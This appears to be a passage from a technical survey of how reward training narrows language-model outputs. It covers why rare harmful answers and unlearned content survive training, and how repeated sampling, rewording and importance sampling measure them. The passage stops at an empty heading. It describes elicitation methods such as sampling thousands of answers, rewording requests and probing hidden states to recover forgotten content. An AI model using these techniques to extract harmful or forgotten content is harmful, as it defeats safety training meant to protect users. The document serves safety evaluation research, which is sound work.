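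Collapse can continue even after every answer is correct. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a graph. The variety of its paths kept falling after it reached 100% accuracy on the training problems. In the set-up they analyse, a correct path earns a reward of 1 and any other path earns 0, so each update amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own correct paths. Each time the model happens to sample a correct path, that path becomes slightly more likely, so chance differences can build up. Subtracting the average reward of the group of sampled answers, as GRPO does, removes this particular effect when all of them are correct.

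In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) defend the usual explanation, that reverse KL makes trained models lose variety. They note that with rewards of 0 and 1, the optimum approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed as β shrinks. That target keeps all the variety among correct answers, yet trained models lose some of it. They attribute the loss to reverse KL because the reward term increasingly dominates its gradient at small β.

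The two accounts are compatible if the optimum is distinguished from the training process that leads to it. With slightly unequal rewards and a weak penalty, the optimum is already narrow, so even perfect training would produce collapse. When rewards are equal, the optimum is not narrow, so any collapse must come from the training steps, sampling noise or limits of the model. Reverse KL's tolerance for omissions can matter in this case, as the example of the two reachable models shows.

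### How good answers fade before training finds them

A good answer can lose probability while its logit rises. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a decent one has 0.9 and 0.59, and a bad one has 0 and 0.40. One policy-gradient step with η = 1 has the following effect.

| Answer | Reward | Logit change | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
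| Best | 1 | +0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.0095 |
| Decent | 0.9 | +0.212 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Bad | 0 | −0.216 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The average reward rises from 0.54 to 0.63 while the best answer becomes rarer. If training continues, the best answer's probability falls to about 0.0003 over several thousand steps. It then takes well over 10,000 more steps to become the most likely answer, because the upward push on its probability has shrunk along with the probability itself.

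Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, call this coverage collapse. They measure coverage as the expected number of samples needed to see a best answer, averaged over prompts. They prove that, in one case with a single prompt, the original model needs at most six samples, but REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, makes the best answers exponentially rare before it recovers. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where ε is the shortfall in reward that the developer will accept, and the number of training steps grows at least as fast. Drawing a few answers from the original model and keeping the best would have solved the problem.

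The proof uses exact gradients and a separate logit for each answer, so neither sampling noise nor shared weights can be the cause. It also holds for any strength of KL penalty towards the original model. The penalty acts like a bonus of $\beta \log(p_{\text{ref}}/p)$ for an answer that has become rarer, which grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which the answer's probability has fallen. In the three-answer example with β = 0.01, a thirtyfold fall in the best answer's probability gives it a bonus of only 0.034, which the policy gradient then multiplies by that tiny probability. A stronger penalty would act sooner, but above β ≈ 0.025 the optimal policy gives the decent answer a higher probability than the best one.

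Huang and colleagues show that periodically replacing the reference with the latest version of the model avoids this dilemma. Each round can use a strong penalty and make a small, safe improvement. If every round gets close enough to its optimum, then for most prompts the model gives a best answer at least half as often as the original did throughout training. In the constructed case, the number of steps grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^3$ instead of exponentially. Ten exact rounds at β = 1 change the odds between answers as much as one exact round at β = 0.1, so resetting the reference doesn't necessarily leave bad answers more likely than a single round would.

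The theorem shows that collapse can happen in one constructed case. Huang and colleagues expect it in real training too, but how often it occurs in large models has to be measured.

### Measured losses of diversity

Researchers usually look for lost variety by comparing pass@1, the share of problems a model solves with one sample, with pass@k, the share it solves at least once in k samples. Suppose a model initially solves each problem in 10% of samples. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@256 is practically 100%. If training raises the success rate to 95% on 70% of the problems and lowers it to 0.01% on the rest, pass@1 rises to about 67% but pass@256 falls to about 71%. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes this pattern of higher pass@1 and lower pass@k as frequent in training on checkable answers.

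On open-ended tasks, the size of the loss depends on how it is measured. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts using GRPO, RLOO (a related method), and two versions of MARA, their own fix.

| Model | Reward on test prompts | Phrase variety | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
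| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Ordinary training made answers about 12% less varied in meaning, while the short phrases in them became more varied. The number of distinct answers barely changed, given a standard error of about 0.25.

### Repairs

MARA changes the target. It picks the good answer *z* that the reference finds most likely and gives every other answer *y* above a quality threshold the reward

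$$r(z) + \beta\big(\log p_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y)\big).$$

The bonus exactly cancels the reference's preference, so all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. With β = 0.1, an answer 100 times rarer than *z* gets a bonus of 0.46. In the task with 1s and 2s, many runs with MARA produced the two numbers almost equally often. In the chat experiment, MARA did not restore the lost variety of meaning. In a drug-design task, it raised the number of different high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834, while broader measures of chemical variety stayed about the same. The rarest answers get the largest bonus, so a rare harmful answer that the reward model mistakes for a good one would gain most.

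*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes another approach, which divides each reward by the answer's current probability. This cancels the p(i) in front of the policy gradient, so the expected push becomes $r(i) - p(i)\sum_j r(j)$. Rare good answers now get a full push on average, and each answer's final probability is proportional to its reward. Bad answers need rewards very close to zero, because one with 1% of a good answer's reward keeps 1% of that answer's probability, and there may be a great many bad answers.

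Kruszewski and colleagues define the target as the original model without its wrong answers. They choose the divergence with a setting, α, that runs from forward KL at 0 to reverse KL at 1. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Low values of α gave the best pass@256 of all the methods they compared, and high values gave the best pass@1.

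*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss that makes the model's preferences among the answers in a sampled group match their rewards. On hard optimization problems such as route planning, solution quality reached 43.9%, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. When the problems were presented as images, it reached 43.1%, compared with 38.4%. Mathematics scores rose by 2.0%. Better solutions are indirect evidence of more varied answers, and the loss can protect only answers that appear in the sampled group.

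Experiments that directly compare the two directions of KL have had conflicting results. Reverse KL worked better for mathematics on Qwen3-1.7B-Base in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), probably because forward KL kept the model too random. Forward KL worked clearly better in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), where it was used to stop the model from discarding plausible rare tokens. The penalties in the two papers pulled towards different distributions, so the results don't show which direction is better in general.

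*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws a distinction that may be more useful for rare harmful outputs. It splits the forward KL penalty into three parts, which cover the total probability of correct answers, the proportions among correct answers and the proportions among wrong ones. An ordinary penalty holds all three near the reference model's values, which keeps some probability on wrong answers. The proposed penalty restricts only the proportions among correct answers. At its optimum, the model is always right and keeps the reference model's variety of correct answers. If "correct" means harmless, this is what developers want, although training must still sample harmful answers to make them less likely.

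### Which unlikely answers training reaches

Training on sampled answers can make unusual harmless answers much rarer while barely affecting harmful ones. Suppose a typical answer has a probability of about 0.95 and a reward of 1, an unusual harmless answer has a probability of 0.05 and a reward of 0.9, and a harmful answer has a probability of one in a million and a reward of 0. Training pushes the unusual answer's logit by about −0.005 and the harmful answer's by about −0.000001. The unusual answer's shortfall in reward is a tenth as large, but training pushes it down nearly 5,000 times as hard. The harmful answer would lose far more at the optimum, but training can remove nearly all of the unusual answer's probability long before it gets close to the optimum.

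The harmful answer loses some probability as the typical answer's logit rises. If the logits can be adjusted freely, the harmful answer falls about tenfold, to one in ten million, by the time the unusual answer has fallen a hundredfold, from 5% to 0.05%. An excellent answer that started at one in a million would fall by nearly the same factor as the harmful one.

On prompts that invite harm, GRPO does less to reduce harmful answers as they become rarer, because it learns only from reward differences within a group of answers. If 1% of answers are harmful, about 7.7% of groups of eight contain at least one. If one in 10,000 is harmful, only 0.08% of groups do. When all eight answers are refusals with the same reward, the reward produces no update, and the remaining probability of a harmful answer doesn't change.

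*SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) describes a related limit for good answers. If a correct answer is too rare in the original model to appear in the training samples, standard reward training with a reverse KL penalty leaves it too rare. The paper's fix is to multiply the reference probabilities by a guide that favours points where the model is uncertain. This change improved both pass@1 and pass@256 on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with three training methods. The guide does not use the reward, so it can also make rare bad answers more likely to be sampled. That could help during training, because those answers can then be penalized.

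Because a real model's outputs share weights, the effects of training are harder to predict than these calculations suggest. Penalizing one harmful answer can make many similar ones less likely, even if training never sampled them. Raising the probability of a good answer can make an unrelated harmful one more likely, as happened when preference training reduced refusals. The diversity experiments above, which scored mathematics, proofs, chat answers and molecules, are good evidence that reward training can reduce the variety of legitimate answers. Until harmful answers are measured directly, the claim that unsampled ones remain possible after training rests on the gradient and sampling arithmetic.

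## What repeated sampling finds in trained models

The direct way to find out whether harmful answers survive training is to give a model the same request many times and count them. Many safety tests collect only one answer per request, or a few. A single answer cannot distinguish a probability of 0 from one of 0.001, because it will be harmless 100% of the time in the first case and 99.9% of the time in the second. By the same arithmetic as for bad tokens in a long answer, if each answer is independently harmful with probability *p*, the chance of at least one harmful answer in *k* is

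$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

| Probability per answer | 1 answer | 100 answers | 1,000 answers | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Many tests use greedy decoding, which can miss even likely outputs. Suppose a model starts its answer with "Sorry" 40% of the time and with each of three words of agreement 20% of the time. Greedy decoding always produces a refusal, although 60% of sampled answers comply.

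A run of harmless sampled answers only sets an upper limit on *p*, the probability of a harmful answer. At 95% confidence, one harmless answer rules out only values of *p* above 95%. When *n* is large, the limit after *n* harmless answers is about 3/*n*, so ten thousand harmless answers put *p* below about 3 in 10,000, and lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million.

### Ten thousand answers to each harmful request

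*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to five open-weight models with safety training. It used 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, worded plainly, with no attempt to trick the model. For each request, it compared one greedy answer with 10,000 answers sampled at a temperature of 1. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and scores of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

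| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The greedy results for the last four models depend on very few requests, since 1.6% of 313 is five and 0.3% is one. The last column gives the percentage of requests that received at least one harmful answer in 10,000, so 74.0% does not mean that Llama-3.1-8B usually complies.

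The ranking of models can also change with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 samples per request, and to more requests after that. This can happen when one model fails fairly often on a few requests and another fails rarely on many. Suppose each sample from model A has a 10% chance of being harmful on 20% of requests and no chance on the rest, while each sample from model B has a 0.1% chance on 60% of requests and no chance on the rest. With 10 samples per request, A gives at least one harmful answer on 13% of requests and B on 0.6%. With 10,000 samples, the figures are 20% for A and 60% for B, though A still produces about 33 times as many harmful answers overall. B is therefore safer for ordinary use, but A fails on fewer requests when someone can ask thousands of times and recognise a useful answer.

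### How far to trust the counts

With 10,000 answers per request, even a very accurate judge can make the results look worse than they are. If the judge mistook one harmless answer in 10,000 for a harmful one, 63% of requests would have at least one false alarm, almost exactly the figure for Qwen2.5-7B. The Olmo-3-7B result suggests that the judge errs less often. Even if all the answers flagged as harmful for Olmo were harmless, an error rate of about 2 in 100,000 would explain its 17.9%. At that rate, false alarms would also affect only 17.9% of requests with Llama-3.1-8B, well below the measured 74.0%. This argument assumes that the judge errs equally often on every model's answers, which may not be true.

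Angell and colleagues list judge error among their limitations. Their judge is a fine-tuned version of Gemma-2B, a small model that can't reliably check whether instructions would work. In one example, it gave a score of 0.75 to an answer that warned of legal penalties and then listed general steps. It can also miss harmful answers, which would make the counts too low. When the judge flags only one or two answers in 10,000 for a request, people could read them and catch the false alarms.

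The percentages probably don't carry over to the largest current systems. The five models have between 1 and 14 billion parameters, do not reason at length before answering, and were tested only on single questions. The test also left out the filters developers can put around a deployed model. Size alone does not explain the differences between the five, since Olmo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B are about the same size.

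A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so it is the natural setting for measuring them. Many products use a lower temperature or truncation, which would usually make rare answers rarer.

An earlier paper, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024), reports a similar gap in three older models of up to 7 billion parameters. For all three, the average toxicity of sampled answers to harmful requests was well above that of greedy answers. Sampling on the scale of Angell and colleagues' test, which needed 3.13 million answers per model, takes a lot of compute, so they also developed an importance-sampling estimator that needs fewer answers.

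### Sampling models that were trained to forget

In tests of unlearning, researchers know exactly which content the model should have forgotten. Scholten and colleagues sampled from a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained the keyword that answered the question. Judging by its greedy answers, the model seemed to have forgotten the books, but for 38% of the questions the upper confidence limit on the probability of a leak was above 10%. An upper limit is higher than the likely value, but only slightly when there are many samples. With 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, a limit of 10% means that about 8.5% of the answers leaked.

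Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how leakage grows as someone keeps asking. Each answer gets a score *S* between 0 and 1 for how much of the forgotten content it reveals. Leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing of *k* answers, averaged over questions:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\Big].$$

If every score is either 0 or 1, this is the average chance that at least one of *k* answers leaks. To estimate it, they sampled *n* = 200 answers per question. If *c* of them leak, the estimate for that question is

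$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* answers that contain no leak. With one leak in 200 answers, the estimate is *k*/200, or 64% at *k* = 128, so one answer wrongly scored as a leak can add 64 percentage points to a question's result. The estimate is correct on average, whereas substituting the observed rate *c*/*n* for *p* in $1-(1-p)^k$ gives a result that is too low on average.

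The researchers used three benchmarks. TOFU, the set of invented author biographies described earlier, supplied 400 questions about 20 authors whom a one-billion-parameter Llama model had to forget. MUSE-News has 100 questions about BBC news articles, and WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of hazardous biology. The table shows leak@k on TOFU, with plain sampling at a temperature of 1. The researchers used a classifier to check whether each answer implied the correct one. The last column gives the average score on content the model was supposed to keep.

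| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 | Kept content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% | 36.9% |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% | 38.2% |
| GradDiff | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% | 36.4% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| NPO with entropy penalty | 24.6% | 51.4% | 76.4% | 37.7% |
| PMC | 1.0% | 4.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% | 39.7% |

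GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the content to forget with cross-entropy on the rest. After either GradDiff or NPO, the model answered about three quarters or more of the questions correctly at least once in 128 tries.

Scholten and colleagues' remedy was the entropy penalty, which makes the model's answers about the forgotten content less varied, so sampling rarely produces anything other than the top answer. It reduced leakage in their tests on a different model but did not help here. One likely reason is that the penalty only works if the top answer is safe, and this model's greedy answers leaked on about 25% of the questions.

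Average leakage doesn't show much of the change between greedy decoding and sampling. For NPO, 19.0% of greedy answers leaked, compared with 20.5% of sampled answers. Sampling introduced leaks in 10.7% of answers to questions with a safe greedy answer, but this was nearly offset by the questions with a leaking greedy answer, where only 62.4% of samples leaked.

### Why one early token matters

A forgotten answer is usually several tokens long, but the first token can account for most of its improbability. Reisizadeh and colleagues give the example of a question about the price of a driving test, where the forgotten answer was £45.50. Once the pound sign had appeared, the model gave the next correct token, "4", an average probability of 0.18. Two later tokens in the price averaged 0.64 and 0.86. These averages come from only two answers that leaked the price, so they don't show how common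 the pattern is.

Unlearning losses can produce this pattern. NPO's gradient, for example, shrinks once the whole answer has become less likely, and making the first token rare is enough to do that. The later tokens can then keep most of their old probabilities. If the first token has a probability of 0.01 and each of four later tokens has 0.8, the model still gives the full answer about once in 240 samples. Greedy decoding never chooses that first token, so it never produces the answer.

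Truncation can hide the answer in the same way. With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU stayed nearly constant as the number of samples grew, even at a temperature of 1. When the most likely token has a probability of at least 0.2, this setting excludes all the others, so the sampler often behaves like greedy decoding. Truncation doesn't change the model's own probabilities, so the content can reappear under other sampling settings.

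### Knowledge or lucky guesses

The retrained model had never seen the biographies of the 20 authors, yet it answered 62.2% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 tries. It must have been guessing, or the classifier must have accepted some wrong answers. Guessing often succeeds with this many tries. If a question about an author's genre has 20 plausible answers, a model that picks one at random has a 5% chance of being right on each try and a 99.9% chance of being right at least once in 128 tries.

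The same is true of the news questions. One was which number would replace 666 on a bus route in Poland. The retrained model gave the correct number, 669, in at least one of 64 samples. Models trained on the article and then put through unlearning did too, so a correct answer alone does not show which models retained the information.

Leakage therefore has to be compared with a retrained model's leakage rather than with zero. NPO's 74.5% is about 12 points above that baseline, which is much less alarming than the raw figure. Random variation in sampling is not the main problem, since the standard deviation at *k* = 128 was only 0.7 percentage points across 25 repeats of the whole measurement.

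A low leakage score can also be misleading. On WMDP-Bio, the model trained with NPO had zero leakage when it had to write its own answers, but only because it produced gibberish.

### Training against the leaks

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose RULE, an unlearning method that works in rounds. Each round samples many answers from the current model and adds those that leak to the content to be forgotten. Training can then penalize many wordings of an answer, including unlikely ones, instead of only the wording in the original data. On TOFU, leakage at 128 samples was just 4.1%, and the model did well on the content it was supposed to keep. PMC, which trains a model on its own preferred answers, also kept leakage low but lost much more of that content.

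A model that had never seen the TOFU biographies would be right by chance far more often than the RULE model's 4.1%. This suggests that the RULE model has learned to avoid the correct answers rather than forgotten them. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) describes a method that uses auxiliary models to remove content. A distilled version of it matched the retrained model on TOFU under the same repeated-sampling test, which is closer to the stated goal of unlearning.

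RULE was much less successful on MUSE-News. Its leakage rose from 15% with one sample to 68% with 128, compared with 23% and 94% for NPO, and it scored lower than NPO on the content to be kept. RULE may have done better on TOFU because it trains on the same questions that the test uses. For MUSE-News, the researchers had to generate training questions from the articles, so the test questions could be new to the model. Rewording the TOFU test questions would show whether the 4.1% depends on the model having trained on them.

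A model can stop giving an answer and still contain the knowledge behind it. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained new output layers, called probes, on the hidden vectors at each layer of unlearned models. The probes often recovered content that the models no longer produced. The paper also proves that a hidden vector can hold information that doesn't affect the output, because the information can lie along a direction that shifts all logits equally, and the softmax cancels such shifts. However, the probes were trained on 80% of the questions and tested on the rest, so they may have learned some of the content from related questions.

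The same paper introduces an unlearning method that trains against such probes. After unlearning with this method, leak@64 was still 73.7% on TOFU and 80.6% on MUSE-News, down from 84.3% and 96.4%. The comparison did not include RULE.

Later fine-tuning on harmless text can restore unlearned content. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that text with similar sentence structure does this more reliably than text on the same topic. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six unlearning methods on models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that unlearned knowledge remains highly vulnerable to recovery, although plain sampling was only one of their three recovery tests.

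### Where the remaining probability comes from

These experiments are good evidence that unwanted answers can keep a small but measurable probability after training, though they do not show why. The softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, but that alone cannot explain coherent harmful answers at rates near one in 10,000. If a model picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 128,000, the chance of producing a particular 100-token answer would be about one in 10⁵¹¹. Even with a vast number of acceptable wordings, such answers would never turn up in a few thousand samples. The model must have learned something that makes most of the tokens in these answers likely.

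The first token of a harmful answer could still be an accident of imperfect training. If training leaves "Sure" with a probability of one in 10,000 in a context where it should be far rarer, a fluent harmful answer could follow whenever the sampler picks it. Harmful answers could also appear at the same rate because of harmful text in pretraining, instruction tuning that rewards helpfulness, or reward training that rarely sampled such answers and so had little chance to penalize them. Similarly, when a model trained to forget a fact still gives the correct answer, it may be remembering the fact or guessing.

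Counting answers from a finished model gives the same number in all these cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need to sample answers to the same requests before and after each stage of training, or train models that differ in only one stage. Angell and colleagues compared five finished models that differ in size, data and training method, so their counts cannot show which of these differences made Olmo-3-7B fail on fewer requests than Llama-3.1-8B.

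## Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Sampling 10,000 answers to a prompt can reveal behaviour with a probability of about one in 10,000. Much smaller probabilities can matter, because a widely used model may answer billions of requests. Measuring a probability of one in a billion by counting would take billions of answers to a single prompt, so researchers estimate it indirectly. They either sample under conditions that make bad outputs common and correct for the oversampling, or extrapolate from the outputs they can measure.

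### Rare answers and rare prompts

If prompt $x$ arrives with probability $D(x)$ and has elicitation probability $p_B(x)$, the overall rate of a behaviour is

$$P(B) = \sum_x D(x)\, p_B(x).$$

A behaviour that appears in one in a million outputs could be spread evenly across prompts or concentrated in a few. If every prompt produces it with probability one in a million, sampling any prompt enough times will reveal it. If instead one prompt in a million produces it every time and the others never do, even ten million samples from an ordinary prompt will reveal nothing, but anyone who finds the right prompt can produce the behaviour on the first try and share the prompt with others.

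Angell and colleagues fix the prompt and estimate how rare the bad answer is. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimate how rare the prompts are for which a particular token is the model's most likely next token. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, also look for rare prompts, but judge whole answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* covers both kinds of rarity by measuring elicitation probabilities for a sample of prompts and predicting the highest ones in a much larger sample.

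### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws answers from a second model, the proposal, which gives bad answers more often than the target model does. Each bad answer then counts in proportion to how likely it is under the target compared with the proposal:

$$\hat p_B(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i), \qquad y_i \sim q.$$

Here $p$ is the target's probability for an answer, $q$ is the proposal's, and $h$ is 1 for a bad answer and 0 for any other.

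Suppose the target begins its answer with "Sure" once in 10,000 times, and those are the only harmful answers. The proposal begins with "Sure" half the time and then continues exactly as the target would. Each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Out of 100 answers from the proposal, about 50 are harmful, so the estimate is about 50 × 0.0002/100 = 0.0001, with a typical error of 10%. Estimating the probability by sampling from the target would take about a million answers to be as precise.

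A poor proposal can make the estimate far too low. Suppose the target also complies by beginning with "Okay" once in 1,000 answers, but the proposal begins that way only once in 100,000. The true probability of a harmful answer is now 0.0011. In about 999 of every 1,000 runs of 100 answers, "Okay" never appears and the estimate stays near 0.0001, eleven times too low. In the remaining run, one answer with a weight of 100 pushes the estimate to about 1. The estimator is unbiased because the average over all runs is correct, but nearly every run understates the risk, and the sampled answers show no sign of the error.

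Long answers make the weights harder to control, because the ratios for individual tokens multiply. If each of 200 tokens is 5% more likely under the target than under the proposal, the answer's weight is about 17,000. A useful proposal must therefore produce bad answers more often while staying close to the target in other respects.

### Estimating the probability of a harmful answer

The ideal proposal would produce only the target's harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target. Every weight would then equal the probability of a harmful answer, so a single sample would be enough. Building this proposal requires already knowing the harmful answers and their probabilities. Angell and colleagues instead make altered versions of the target that give harmful answers more often, and choose the version that comes closest to the ideal on a tenth of the requests. To avoid extreme weights,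 they can blend the altered model's token probabilities with the target's, or switch back to the target after the opening of an answer.

They compared estimates from 1,000 proposal answers per request with their earlier count from 10,000 direct samples. The two mostly agreed for all five models. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting and can estimate probabilities near 0.0001 from 500 samples. About 95% of runs with 500 direct samples would contain no example of a behaviour that rare. The reduction in samples is far smaller than in the "Sure" example because real weights vary a lot between answers.

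Importance sampling also worked on ordinary questions that might lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts. On 20 questions of each kind and with two models, it was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was largest for flattery, the rarer of the two behaviors.

The comparison left out requests for which the 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer, so it doesn't test estimates of much smaller probabilities. Some of the published estimates are far below the tested range, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4. The estimate for one request to Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero, which can only mean that the sample contained no harmful answer, since the softmax gives every answer some probability. The direct counts are also imprecise when harmful answers are few. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.0005 to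 0.0018 for the true probability.

The method alters the model and needs its exact probabilities, so outsiders cannot apply it to a model they can reach only through a company's interface. The judge's mistakes also affect the result. If the judge wrongly flags an answer that is common under the target, that answer's large weight can dominate the estimate.

#### How rewording changes the estimate

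Angell and colleagues then had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated probability rose from 0.0002 with the original wording to 0.45 with the most effective rewording.

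Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect, but direct sampling confirmed that much of it is real. The table shows how many of 100 requests received at least one harmful answer in 100 samples.

| Model | Original wording | Rewording with the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

Some rewordings also made the request milder. For example, a request for help to "trick" a shop into a refund became a question about how to proceed legally, so part of the change may be a reasonable response to a different request. Even so, a low estimate for one wording is weak evidence that the model will refuse the same request in other words.

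### Searching for rare prompts

Wu and Hilton were the first to systematically compare methods for estimating how rarely prompts lead a language model to produce a given output. Their work concerns behaviour that may never occur in training but could become common later, for example because attackers choose the prompts. Webb and colleagues had studied the same problem in computer vision in 2019.

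The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight artificial distributions of prompts, such as random hexadecimal strings or random English words. The task was to estimate the probability that a chosen token would have the highest logit. Each model was run on about 4.3 billion prompts to find the true probabilities, and only target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 were kept. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for direct sampling to give a useful estimate.

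Two of the methods apply importance sampling to prompts. One samples each position independently, favoring tokens that tend to raise the target's logit. The other takes a random walk through possible prompts, changing one token at a time, and spends more time where the target's logit is high. It can find tokens that raise the logit only in combination.

The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, work without a prompt that produces the target token. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then uses the curve to calculate how often the target's logit would be the highest. The other splits each observed hidden vector into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,000 vectors, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share that would make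 the target token the most likely.

To score an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$, they used the loss $p/\hat p - \log(p/\hat p) - 1$, which is larger for an underestimate than for an overestimate by the same factor. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to an estimate about 4 times too low or 11 times too high. The table gives averages over the eight distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
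|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve for the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined hidden vectors | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Prompt search, independent positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Prompt search, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Searching for prompts worked best, and the random walk was clearly the best method in the largest model, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. Recombining hidden vectors worked better than guessing but worse than the searches, even with more samples, because the two parts are not independent.

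These losses make every method look more accurate than it would be in practice. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton corrected each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens from the same distribution. Someone estimating an unknown risk would have no true probabilities to fit the formula to.

Extrapolation could still be useful when no search finds a prompt that triggers the behaviour, because importance sampling then returns zero whatever the true probability is. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is practically impossible, but the hash's probability is easy to estimate if one treats the output as random.

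They also propose using such estimates as a training loss. Minimizing an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, which finds prompts that cause bad outputs and trains on them. Minimizing an extrapolated estimate could lower the probability of bad outputs that nobody has managed to trigger. Their experiments did not test this, and a method that works for one token after random text may not work for long harmful answers to real requests.

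Several papers from 2026 address the problem. Eshra and colleagues list Kim and colleagues' *Measuring Nines of Reliability*, which studies rare outcomes over a distribution of prompts, specifically mathematics problems that models nearly always solve. Dorman and colleagues' *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* samples rare answers with a random walk rather than an altered model. According to Angell and colleagues, its experiments measure the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories, so they do not test harmful answers.

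### Forecasting from the worst prompts seen so far

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* forecasts how high elicitation probabilities will go when a model receives far more prompts than its developers tested. It relies on extreme-value theory, which describes the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, tends towards one of only three families of distributions, much as their average tends towards a bell curve.

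The paper assumes one of these, the Gumbel family, for the score $-\log(-\log p)$, which rises with the elicitation probability $p$. In the upper tail of a Gumbel distribution, the share of prompts above a given score shrinks exponentially as the score rises. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore raises the expected highest score by the same amount. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ reaches, then

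$$-\log Q(n) = c\, n^{-\beta},$$

where *c* and β are positive constants. The researchers estimate them by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set.

Suppose $Q(n)$ is one in 100 million at 100 prompts and one in a million at 1,000. The exponent of ten has shrunk by a quarter, from −8 to −6, with a tenfold increase in prompts. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, the forecast is about 0.00003 at 10,000 prompts, 0.0004 at 100,000 and 0.003 at a million.

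#### How accurate the forecasts were

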